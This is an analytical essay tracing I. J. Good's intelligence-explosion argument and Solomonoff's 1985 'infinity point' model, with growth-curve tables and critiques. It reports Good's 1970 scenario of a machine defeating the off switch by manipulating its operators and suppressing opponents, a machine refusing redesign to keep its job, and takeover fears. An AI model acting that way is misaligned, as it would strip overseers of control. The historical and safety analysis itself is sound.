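# I. J. Good's Intelligence Explosion and Ray Solomonoff's Infinity Point

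## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is a finite-time singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability that would begin once machines can design better machines. The term comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. His argument includes no equation or rate of progress, and nothing in it becomes infinite.

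A growth equation has a finite-time singularity if its solution grows without bound as time approaches a particular moment and has no value at that moment. Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave such an equation for a community of computer scientists made up partly of machines. Solomonoff called the moment the "infinity point", and at the level of spending he assumed, it came roughly 11 years after the start.

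### The two authors

Good (1916–2009), the son of a London watchmaker, took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, in 1941. He was the main statistician under Alan Turing in the work on the German Enigma cipher, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. After the war he helped design an early computer at Manchester, returned to signals intelligence for a decade, and in 1967 settled at Virginia Tech in the United States. His field was Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence raises or lowers. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian statistics and traces some of his ideas to the Enigma work. He also liked to speculate in print, and edited an anthology of "partly baked ideas" three years before the ultraintelligence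 paper came out (Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*).

Solomonoff (1926–2009) came from Cleveland, Ohio, and was about 16 when he began to study induction, the drawing of probable conclusions from examples. He later studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1956 he was one of about ten people at the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) adds that he stayed the whole summer. Most of his colleagues built programs that reasoned by strict logic, but he argued for using probability. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, by his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), describes this position as controversial for decades. From 1970 he worked mostly alone, as the only employee of a company called Oxbridge Research.

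Solomonoff is best known for algorithmic probability, which he published in 1960. The idea involves a computer that can run any program and is given the results of coin tosses as its program. The algorithmic probability of a sequence of symbols is the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence. A given program ten binary digits long turns up on average once in 1,024 tries, and one twenty digits long about once in a million, so a sequence that a short program can produce is far more likely than one that needs a long program. To predict how a sequence will continue, one compares the probabilities of its possible continuations. Solomonoff's 1985 growth model doesn't use algorithmic probability. It involves a community, the price of computing, a budget and time, so a reader could accept it while rejecting algorithmic probability altogether.

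### Growth that feeds itself

The feedback loop at issue here is one in which a product improves the process that made it. A workshop that builds lathes, for example, can use this year's lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate one next year. Most production doesn't work this way, and a bakery can make a million loaves without improving its ovens.

Economists have found such loops outside computing. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes one by Michael Kremer, in which a larger population contains more people with good ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports a larger population. AI already helps to improve AI a little. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which researchers have used AI to find better methods of training neural networks, to multiply matrices with less computation, and to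 write code for the next AI system. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the extreme case, in which the machine does all the design work.

The existence of a feedback loop says little about how fast growth will be. Savings at a fixed interest rate form a loop, since the interest earns interest, but the balance remains finite at every date. The speed depends on whether the growing quantity also raises its own percentage growth rate.

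### Three curves

Suppose three quantities all start at 1.

- The linear one gains a quarter of its starting size every year.
- The exponential one doubles every four years, which is the pace that Solomonoff assumed for computing power per dollar when humans alone do the research.
- The hyperbolic one is 1 divided by the years remaining until a fixed date, here eight years off. (That would make it start at 1/8, so the table multiplies it by eight.)

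| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 7.9 | 2.98 | 3.93 | 80 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | no value |

In year four all three quantities have exactly doubled, and before that the hyperbolic one is the smallest. It would be hard to tell which curve a quantity was following from slightly noisy measurements of the first four years.

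The reason why only the hyperbolic quantity reaches infinity at a date is easiest to see from the time that each doubling takes, in years:

| Doubling | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 32 | 4 | 0.5 |
| First ten together | 4,092 | 40 | 7.99 |

A hyperbolic quantity doubles whenever the time left before its singularity halves. If eight years remain, successive doublings take 4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. These times never add up to more than eight years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year eight. An exponentially growing quantity is finite at every date. If it doubles every four years, it completes 25 doublings in a century, which multiply its starting size by about 33 million, and it is still finite after a thousand doublings in four thousand years.

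In algebra, exponential growth follows the equation dN/dt = N/T, where N is the size and T is a constant number of years. Doubling the size doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth follows dN/dt = N²/C, where C is another constant, so doubling the size quadruples the yearly gain. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends looking at the reciprocal, 1/N. Under the hyperbolic equation, 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year, so its graph is a straight line that slopes down to zero, and N is infinite when 1/N reaches zero. Under the exponential equation, 1/N keeps halving but never reaches zero.

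Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord gives examples of curves that overtake every exponential but remain finite at every date.

### What happens when the date arrives

One well-known finite-time singularity was predicted for last month. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbola to 24 historical estimates of world population, and the fitted curve became infinite on that date. They chose the day as a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on this curve the population's doubling time would fall from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed by Gibbs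 (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

When the predicted day came, the world had a little over 8 billion people. With the constant that Yakovenko quotes from the 1960 paper (C = 180 billion person-years), the formula gives about 26 billion for late 2019, seven years before the predicted day, when the true figure was under 8 billion. The formula had done well earlier, but sources differ on when it stopped working. A historian in Gibbs's article calls its projections relatively accurate through the 1980s and says it faltered around 1993. Sandberg puts the break at about 1970, and Yakovenko, who refitted the curve to newer data with an end date of 2030, puts it after 2000. These dates need not conflict, because data drift away from a curve gradually and the date of the break depends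 on how much drift one accepts. The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation had no term for.

Von Foerster would probably not have been embarrassed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the 1960 paper as suggesting that social, biological or ecological limits would regulate population long before it became infinite.

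Scientists ordinarily treat an infinity in an equation as a sign that the equation no longer describes the real system at that point. Newton's formula for gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance. Physicists take this to mean that the formula leaves out the size of real bodies, not that infinite forces exist. Yakovenko gives an example closer to the growth curves. In certain crystals, the response to an electric field follows a hyperbola as the temperature nears a critical value, and its reciprocal falls in a straight line towards zero. The material changes phase at that temperature, so the infinity in the formula marks a real event, although nothing in the crystal becomes infinite.

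Solomonoff took the same view of his own result. He wrote that such infinities usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", thought infinity "a bit high" as a forecast, and settled for a hundredfold growth of the research community. Pointing out that nothing can be infinite therefore doesn't refute his model or any other growth model. Sandberg complains that people dismiss the whole subject on those grounds, and argues that a model's plausibility depends on how well it fits the past and present, where its values are still finite. Ord adds that a hyperbola may hold for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of ability. In the eight-year example above, the quantity passes 100 times its starting size with 29 days to go and 1,000 times with three, so a ceiling at 1,000 times would change the predicted growth only in the last three days.

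The population record is less favourable than that case. If population left the hyperbola in 1993, it did so after about one more doubling from 1960, with half the time between 1960 and the predicted singularity still remaining. That point corresponds to year four in the first table, where the three columns have only just begun to diverge. A hyperbola's fit to the early data is therefore weak evidence that the steep part will ever come.

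### Nine meanings of "singularity"

Writers on AI use "singularity" to mean many things besides the point where an equation's solution becomes infinite. Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature.

| | Sense | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
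| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems produce still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Something more intelligent than humans comes into being |
| E | Prediction horizon | Change is so fast, or the new minds so superior, that nobody now can foresee what follows |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance from humans to their successors |
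| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays better and better but makes the system unstable, until a crisis |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where speeding up turns into slowing down |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite after a finite time |

Sandberg connects the "accelerating change" sense of "singularity" with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. This sense does not require anything to become infinite, since an ordinary exponential qualifies. He credits the intelligence explosion to Good and the prediction horizon to Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist. The prediction horizon concerns what forecasters can know. It does not require a growth curve of any particular shape, because a single machine far cleverer than any human could make the future unpredictable even if it never improved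 itself. "Infinite progress" is the finite-time singularity taken literally, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

The different senses of "singularity" are easy to confuse. Grace Solomonoff calls the infinity point an early version of the singularity that Kurzweil later made popular. But according to Sandberg's summary, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out any growth fast enough to reach infinity, because he thought infinite information was very unlikely.

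Sandberg also sorts the mathematical models by letter and puts Solomonoff's under A, B and I, but not under C, which is Good's. That may be an oversight, but there is a real gap between the two ideas. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, but he did not say how much better or how long the work would take. If every machine took four years to build and beat its designer by the same amount, ability would follow the linear column of the first table. If each machine instead beat its designer by the same factor, ability would follow the exponential column. In both cases human intelligence would end up far behind, as Good expected. In Solomonoff's model, however, the community of researchers becomes infinite on a particular date. Does Good's argument lead to that result?

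## Where did Good's idea come from, and how did his view of it change?

In his 1965 paragraph on the intelligence explosion, Good cites three of his earlier texts: a book review from 1951, a research report from 1959 and an essay from 1962. Only the later two mention an explosion, and he used the word in slightly different senses. Others had come near the idea before him. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1948 and 1949 on machines that could build more complicated machines, and in 1951 Alan Turing warned that thinking machines would soon overtake people.

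### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build something at least as complicated as itself. He used "complication" to mean how difficult a machine's tasks are, not how intricate the machine looks. He remarked in a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949 that two opposite answers both seem obvious. One is that each generation should be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the other plus rules for assembling it. The other is that complication can be maintained or even increase, because living things reproduce and have evolved far more complicated descendants.

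He resolved this with a design for a machine that copies itself, which he had described a year earlier in the lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1948). The machine floats in a large store of loose parts and has three units. Unit A builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Unit B copies instructions. Unit C controls the other two. It has A build the new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C, the new machine is exactly like its parent and can repeat the process. If they also describe another device, the machine builds that device as well as a copy of itself.

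Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make their equals or superiors. In the 1949 lecture he guessed that this minimum, which he called a "critical size", lay in the millions of parts, and said that above it machines' production of other machines "can become explosive". He warned that these ideas would stay vague until somebody had defined complication properly.

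*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and judges that von Neumann came very close to the intelligence explosion. But von Neumann's machine assembles what its instructions describe, and he noted that a bigger and more complex product needs correspondingly bigger instructions. Somebody has to supply those, or they could arise through chance alterations, as they do through mutations in living things, though he expected most such alterations to be fatal. Good's machine would write the instructions for its successor itself, and write them better than its human designers could.

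It's hard to tell whether Good took anything from von Neumann. Good used both "explosion" and "critical size" on one page in 1959, but the Illinois lectures didn't appear in print until 1966. The 1959 report cites von Neumann only on how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. Turing may be the likelier source for "critical size". His 1950 article on machine thinking, which Good cites in the 1962 essay, compares a mind with an atomic pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

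### Turing's warning

In a 1951 talk on how machines might learn and improve, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (quoted by lukeprog). In a broadcast the same year, he said that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*), but that the human species would still feel "greatly humbled".

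These remarks include both the speed and the danger, but not the step that Good's argument depends on, in which a machine designs its successor. According to the documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good and Turing had already talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park. It would therefore be difficult to separate their ideas by 1951.

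### A book review

The earliest text that Good cites is his own review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a course of lectures on computers (Good, 1951, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). Most of the review is routine. Good goes through the chapters, recommends the book, and notes that the name index omits a Mr Mallock.

Near the end, Good came to a question Hartree had left open, whether machines will ever "think for themselves". He took this to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. If any future machine could do that, he argued, so could a machine designed before 1948, though perhaps inconveniently. It would need only a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. Good thought a machine that was nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He added that a machine would probably go from being a man's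 intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming".

Good then drops the subject as too speculative for such a matter-of-fact book. His 1951 review links a machine's power over its own program to its overtaking of people, but it doesn't mention a chain of machines or an explosion. In 1962 he cited the same page in support of an "explosive development in science", though the page contains nothing about the pace of science. He may have thought it obvious that a machine able to program itself wouldn't stop at the human level, or he may have been reading a later idea into his earlier remark.

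### The perceptron report

The full argument appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM report based on a lecture Good gave at the company's research laboratory in December 1958. A perceptron was a machine made of simple artificial neurons with random connections to a grid of sensors. The experimenter trained it to tell shapes apart by reinforcing the neurons that produced correct answers. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, had by then withdrawn his theorems about it. Good dryly listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions, since it had attracted publicity and a grant of $100,000.

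He liked the random networks, though, and guessed that an intelligent machine would combine them with a general-purpose computer. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people have fully analysed, and the networks would do the rest. In 1951 he had thought a program on an existing computer would be enough.

Good describes the explosion on the last page. Once engineers have a machine that is "good enough", they can set it to design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People will hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the matter, so Good says the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

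Good therefore had the argument, including its warning of danger, more than six years before the famous version was published. Barrat dates both IBM's request and the birth of the intelligence explosion too late, placing the first in 1960 and the second in talks Good gave two years later.

On the same page, Good gives another reason to expect a sudden change, which is missing from the 1965 paragraph. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near "the critical size". Once engineers reached that size, the world would soon go from having no very good machines to having plenty of excellent ones. This reasoning doesn't require machines that design machines. If a brain is useless at half the critical size and excellent at full size, the change would be abrupt even if people designed and built every machine themselves.

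He therefore thought research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He was already judging lines of research partly by how much warning each would give.

Earlier in the report, Good describes a hierarchy of learning that a modern reader might connect with the explosion, though he did not. He defines learning as changing a procedure, in the light of experience, so that it tends to serve its aim better. He calls the method of making those changes a procedure of type II. Improving that method is learning of type II, and the hierarchy continues upwards in the same way. A machine capable of this would improve its own ability to improve, so the feedback loop would run inside one machine instead of from each machine to the next. Good used the hierarchy only to speculate about the layers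 of the brain's cortex.

### From a lizard to Newton

Good's 1959 argument started from a machine that was already good enough, and he hadn't explained how to build one. He proposed a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), his own contribution to the anthology of partly baked ideas. He observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million or so of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that anyone who could do that could probably build the equal of a baby at many times the expense, and the equal of the baby Newton, or better, at a slightly higher cost. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

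The route relies on how long evolution took as a measure of each stage's difficulty. Good had given a reason to doubt that measure three years earlier, when he called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind". A blind search may take a billion years to find something an engineer considers easy, or quickly find something that baffles engineers. Programs could already play draughts in 1962, as the essay mentions, although lizards cannot, so machines were evidently not acquiring abilities in the order animals had.

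The machine Good described in 1962 is also more modest than the one in his 1965 paper, which can design machines by definition. The earlier machine starts with roughly the potential of one human genius and has to be educated. It can improve on its own design because its builders have taught it that design.

In a note to the essay, Good explains that by "explosive" he means "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Here he is describing an explosion of science. He expected "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine, and thought that the machines might push human scientists into the background. He did not write of an explosion of intelligence until 1965. The 1962 definition compares the speed of progress with the past, so steady exponential growth would satisfy it if the doubling time were short enough.

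Good was optimistic about the machines' political effects. He expected them to give useful political and economic advice, which people would need because the machines would have caused unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he presumed that the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together, which he called "a possible route to world government". He was at least partly joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but he expressed the same hope seriously in the first sentence of the 1965 paper, where he wrote that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

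### Why the off switch may fail

By 1970 Good was giving more space to what could go wrong. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in an environmental journal, Good (1970) proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. In the extracts that lukeprog gives, he argued that the consequences would be so enormous, "good or bad", that the subject deserved attention even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

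Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power, much as Turing had in the broadcast. Good answered with a story in which the machine begins by recommending who should operate it. It suggests paying the operators well and picks older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if that isn't enough, imprisoned or executed.

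Nobody in the early part of this story is forced to do anything. The machine gives advice that suits the people who receive it, and by the time anyone wants to use the switch, the person next to it doesn't want to. The story assumes that people already rely on the machine's recommendations about staffing, as they probably would in a society that had handed over its scientific and political problems, which Good expected to happen. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, "if possible, just as we should with politicians", whereas in 1959 he had written simply of giving machines the right aim.

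The 1970 paper also considers a future in which machines take over, people die out, and the machines can't be conscious. The mach
society would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but no one would be there to experience it. Good called this a "zombie world" and gave it a value of zero. He thought that the many human societies in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury had a value below zero, so the zombie world was preferable to them. He didn't claim that it was better than a happy human society, but by this reasoning human extinction was no longer automatically the worst outcome.

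Good's next proposal, from 1982, seems to conflict with his previous one. Philosophers had failed to settle the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and he wondered whether anyone had to settle them before building an ethical machine. In a passage that lukeprog also quotes, he wrote that one approach which "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it. But as he had pointed out in 1970, a machine with bad motives could give whatever answer served them, and the people asking would be in a poor position to notice. His 1965 paper is circular in the same way, since it relies on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it.

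### "Survival" and "extinction"

Good's last known comment on the subject dates from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, and nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it.

In the quoted passage, Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, says that he wrote it during the Cold War, and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks competition between countries makes it impossible to keep the machines from taking over, and he compares humanity to lemmings. He also repeats a remark from 1965 that man will probably construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image.

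Good withdraws his judgement that humanity needs an ultraintelligent machine to survive, though he only "suspects" extinction and states the takeover more firmly. He doesn't withdraw the argument that machines would design better machines, and his fear makes most sense if he still believed it. His wording therefore supports a narrower change than the U-turn Barrat describes or the change of mind about the intelligence explosion that Pendleton remembered.

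Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. His view of governments changed more sharply. In 1962 he imagined the American and Russian machines merging into one, and in 1970 he was still discussing "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. By 1998 he saw rivalry between countries as the reason nobody would be able to stop.

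## Does Good's 1965 argument go through?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which he still seems to have accepted in 1998, takes up about one page of a paper more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest sets out a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, because Good expected the builders of the first ultraintelligent machine to model it on the brain. The argument doesn't depend on that theory. If Good was wrong about the brain, engineers might need longer to build the first machine, or might build it in some other way, but his reasons for thinking it could design better machines would be the same.

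### A machine modelled on the brain

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second and correspond to a single thought. He added smaller, more tightly connected groups, which he called subassemblies. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly comes next. One idea reminds a person of another if the two ideas' assemblies share subassemblies. The meaning of a sentence, for the person who hears it, is roughly the set of subassemblies it leaves active. Good thought brains store meanings because doing so requires fewer links. If people could word every proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that linked wordings would need 10,000 links for each link between meanings.

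Good expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. Computers would soon send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel. Good thought parallelism mattered most for recall. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million possible pairs, and a machine that searched lists of associations one at a time would be slow, whereas a network could search everywhere at once. A network could also learn by reinforcement, as the perceptron did, so people could teach it much as they teach a child, without first solving the philosophical problem of meaning. Good wasn't certain of any of this, and allowed that reliable components might make so much parallelism unnecessary. He also thought that builders could make up for a lack of ingenuity with money, since a carelessly designed machine of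 ten trillion components might be as good as a well-designed one of a billion.

### The steps

Good wrote the argument informally, gave one premise only in answer to a critic, and left others for the reader to supply. In order, the steps are:

1. People can build a machine with ordinary human intellectual ability.
2. If they can do that, they can build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the cost.
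3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine does it far better than any human.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine could design a better one still, and so on.
6. The machines will actually do this.
7. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

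Good doesn't say that the process repeats, though *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes repetition as implicit in his paragraph. He also doesn't say outright that the machines will carry it out. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once there was an ultraintelligent machine, but he called the double-cost premise only "fairly probable".

Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...".

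### Twice the price of an ordinary mind

The double-cost premise is Good's reply to the scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But the usual method doesn't produce ultraintelligence, and Good thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

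Good gave no calculation for the factor of two. In 1962 he had guessed that going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost, and by 1965 he was aiming well beyond Newton. He came closest to giving a reason in a note to the 1962 essay, where he asked why people aren't cleverer. He suggested that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, as a company or a country can be, but he preferred more ordinary explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without becoming too noisy, and a bigger head might make people top-heavy. If anatomy limits human intelligence, a machine of twice the size could go well past the human limit, because it doesn't have to fit in a head that a neck can support. If the limit is organisation, doubling the hardware might only produce a disorganised machine.

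Even a well-organised machine might gain little from doubling its computing power. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rise by a roughly fixed amount each time their computing power is multiplied by a given factor. If intelligence follows the same pattern, each doubling adds the same amount. Nobody knows whether one such increase would be enough to take a machine from the level of an ordinary person to far beyond every genius.

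The argument doesn't depend heavily on the exact factor. Even at a hundred times the cost of an ordinary mind, the explosion would still follow as long as somebody paid. Good's argument does require that more money continue to buy more intelligence past the human level.

### A megakeynes

Good argued that such a machine would be worth its price. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", though he added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought that simulating every neuron in a human brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per neuron. But he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, without seeing the machine first.

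On these figures, spending a millikeynes would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were one in a billion. However, the calculation assumes that success would be beneficial, and the case for building the machine depends much more on that assumption than on the size of the figures. Good expected the machine to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also mentioned that it might make the human race redundant. If the two outcomes were equally likely and equally large, the machine's expected value would be zero, and even a cheap project would not be worth its cost.

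### Docile enough

Whether the outcome is good or bad depends largely on Good's proviso that the machine be docile. The explosion itself doesn't depend on it, because the seven steps concern what machines can and will do, and a disobedient machine could design a better successor just as well as an obedient one. Docility matters only to Good's claim about the last invention. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky both quote Good's paragraph but stop just before the proviso, which makes the claim appear unconditional.

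To meet Good's condition, the machine would have to be obedient, know how people could control it, and tell them truthfully. It would also have to work out how people could control its successors. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use, so instructions for controlling the first machine might not work on the third.

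The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, raises a similar difficulty about having AI do the research on alignment, a plan now popular among AI developers. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what is good for people. Conitzer calls full automation of this work "a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people did. They would have no later chance to correct a mistake in it. He would still prefer such a system to none if an explosion were going to happen anyway. His objection applies to Good's proviso too, since people would have to make the first machine docile before they could trust its advice.

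### The machine that refuses, and the ceiling

Good also answered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself instead, gradually acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. This answers the objection for a machine that fears being replaced but is happy to grow, though not for one that is content as it is or expects its much-altered future self to want different things. Yudkowsky argues that reluctance would be unusual, since a machine can pursue almost any goal better if it becomes more capable. He suggests setting aside the reluctant machine until researchers know how fast a willing one could improve.

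In his 1962 essay, Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he considered the possibility that it did. Machines might then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating and writing music, without ever matching gifted people. In that case, he thought the main hope for an explosive development of science would lie in specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way for machines to get past the ceiling.

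Those odds concern a ceiling below human genius. A ceiling slightly above the first ultraintelligent machine would also stop the explosion, and Good doesn't discuss this. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to think intelligence can exceed the human level, but a weaker reason to think it can go much beyond a machine that already far surpasses humans.

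### How much better, and how soon?

Much of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all human intellectual activity. By this definition, the machine is a better designer than any human. If humans designed it, it should be able to improve on their design, provided that something better is possible. Part of the conclusion also follows from the definition, since such a machine has left human intelligence far behind before it designs anything.

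Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs a computer. A machine could outdo every engineer individually and still design worse computers than the organisation of thousands of engineers that built it. Running many copies of the machine might solve this problem, though Good doesn't mention this.

The definition compares machines only with people, so it doesn't support any step after the first successor. The chain continues only if each new machine is better specifically at designing machines, and "better" might instead mean better at medicine or cheaper to run. Even if the chain continues, it needn't lead to much more intelligence. If the first ultraintelligent machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine in this endless series designs a better one,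 as Good's argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good's argument therefore implies continued improvement without establishing its rate. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* counts accelerating growth as a component of any singularity hypothesis, and Good's premises don't imply it.

Chalmers parodies Good's argument in *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on his article of the same name. A teacher had remarked at a discussion in Berkeley that what is true of designing artificial systems may also be true of teaching people, which gave him the idea. Suppose that we teach someone to be a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things that teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion".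 Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better can't necessarily make pupils 10% better at teaching, and that the limited capacity of the human brain may lead to diminishing returns. Machine design may well differ from teaching in both respects. But Good's argument has the same form as the parody, and that form alone can't justify the word "unquestionably", so the argument also needs a fact about machine design that isn't true of teaching.

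### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers divides Good's argument into three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

| Chalmers's premise | His support for it | What Good had in its place |
|---|---|---|
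| There will be AI, within centuries | Engineers could copy the workings of the brain, or achieve by intelligent effort what evolution achieved blindly | An assumption that people can build a machine of ordinary ability |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades | The method that produces AI will probably be one that people can extend | The double-cost premise |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++, within decades | More intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems | The observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity |

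An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Good could answer Bowden better with this idea than with the double-cost premise. Sexual reproduction isn't extendible because, as Chalmers remarks, doing it better doesn't produce cleverer babies. Training a machine probably is, because people can improve the learning procedure and train for longer. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Good's hundred-billion-dollar simulation would therefore have been a poor starting point for ultraintelligence, unless its builders learned enough from it to design something else. The learning network he favoured would have been a better starting point.

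Good doesn't say how large the gains would be. The claim about design ability, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, fills that gap and rules out the shrinking series. If each system is at least 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. The thesis puts no limit on how long 49 generations take. They would take nearly five centuries at ten years each, or about four years at a month each. To justify "within decades", Chalmers also assumes that these systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

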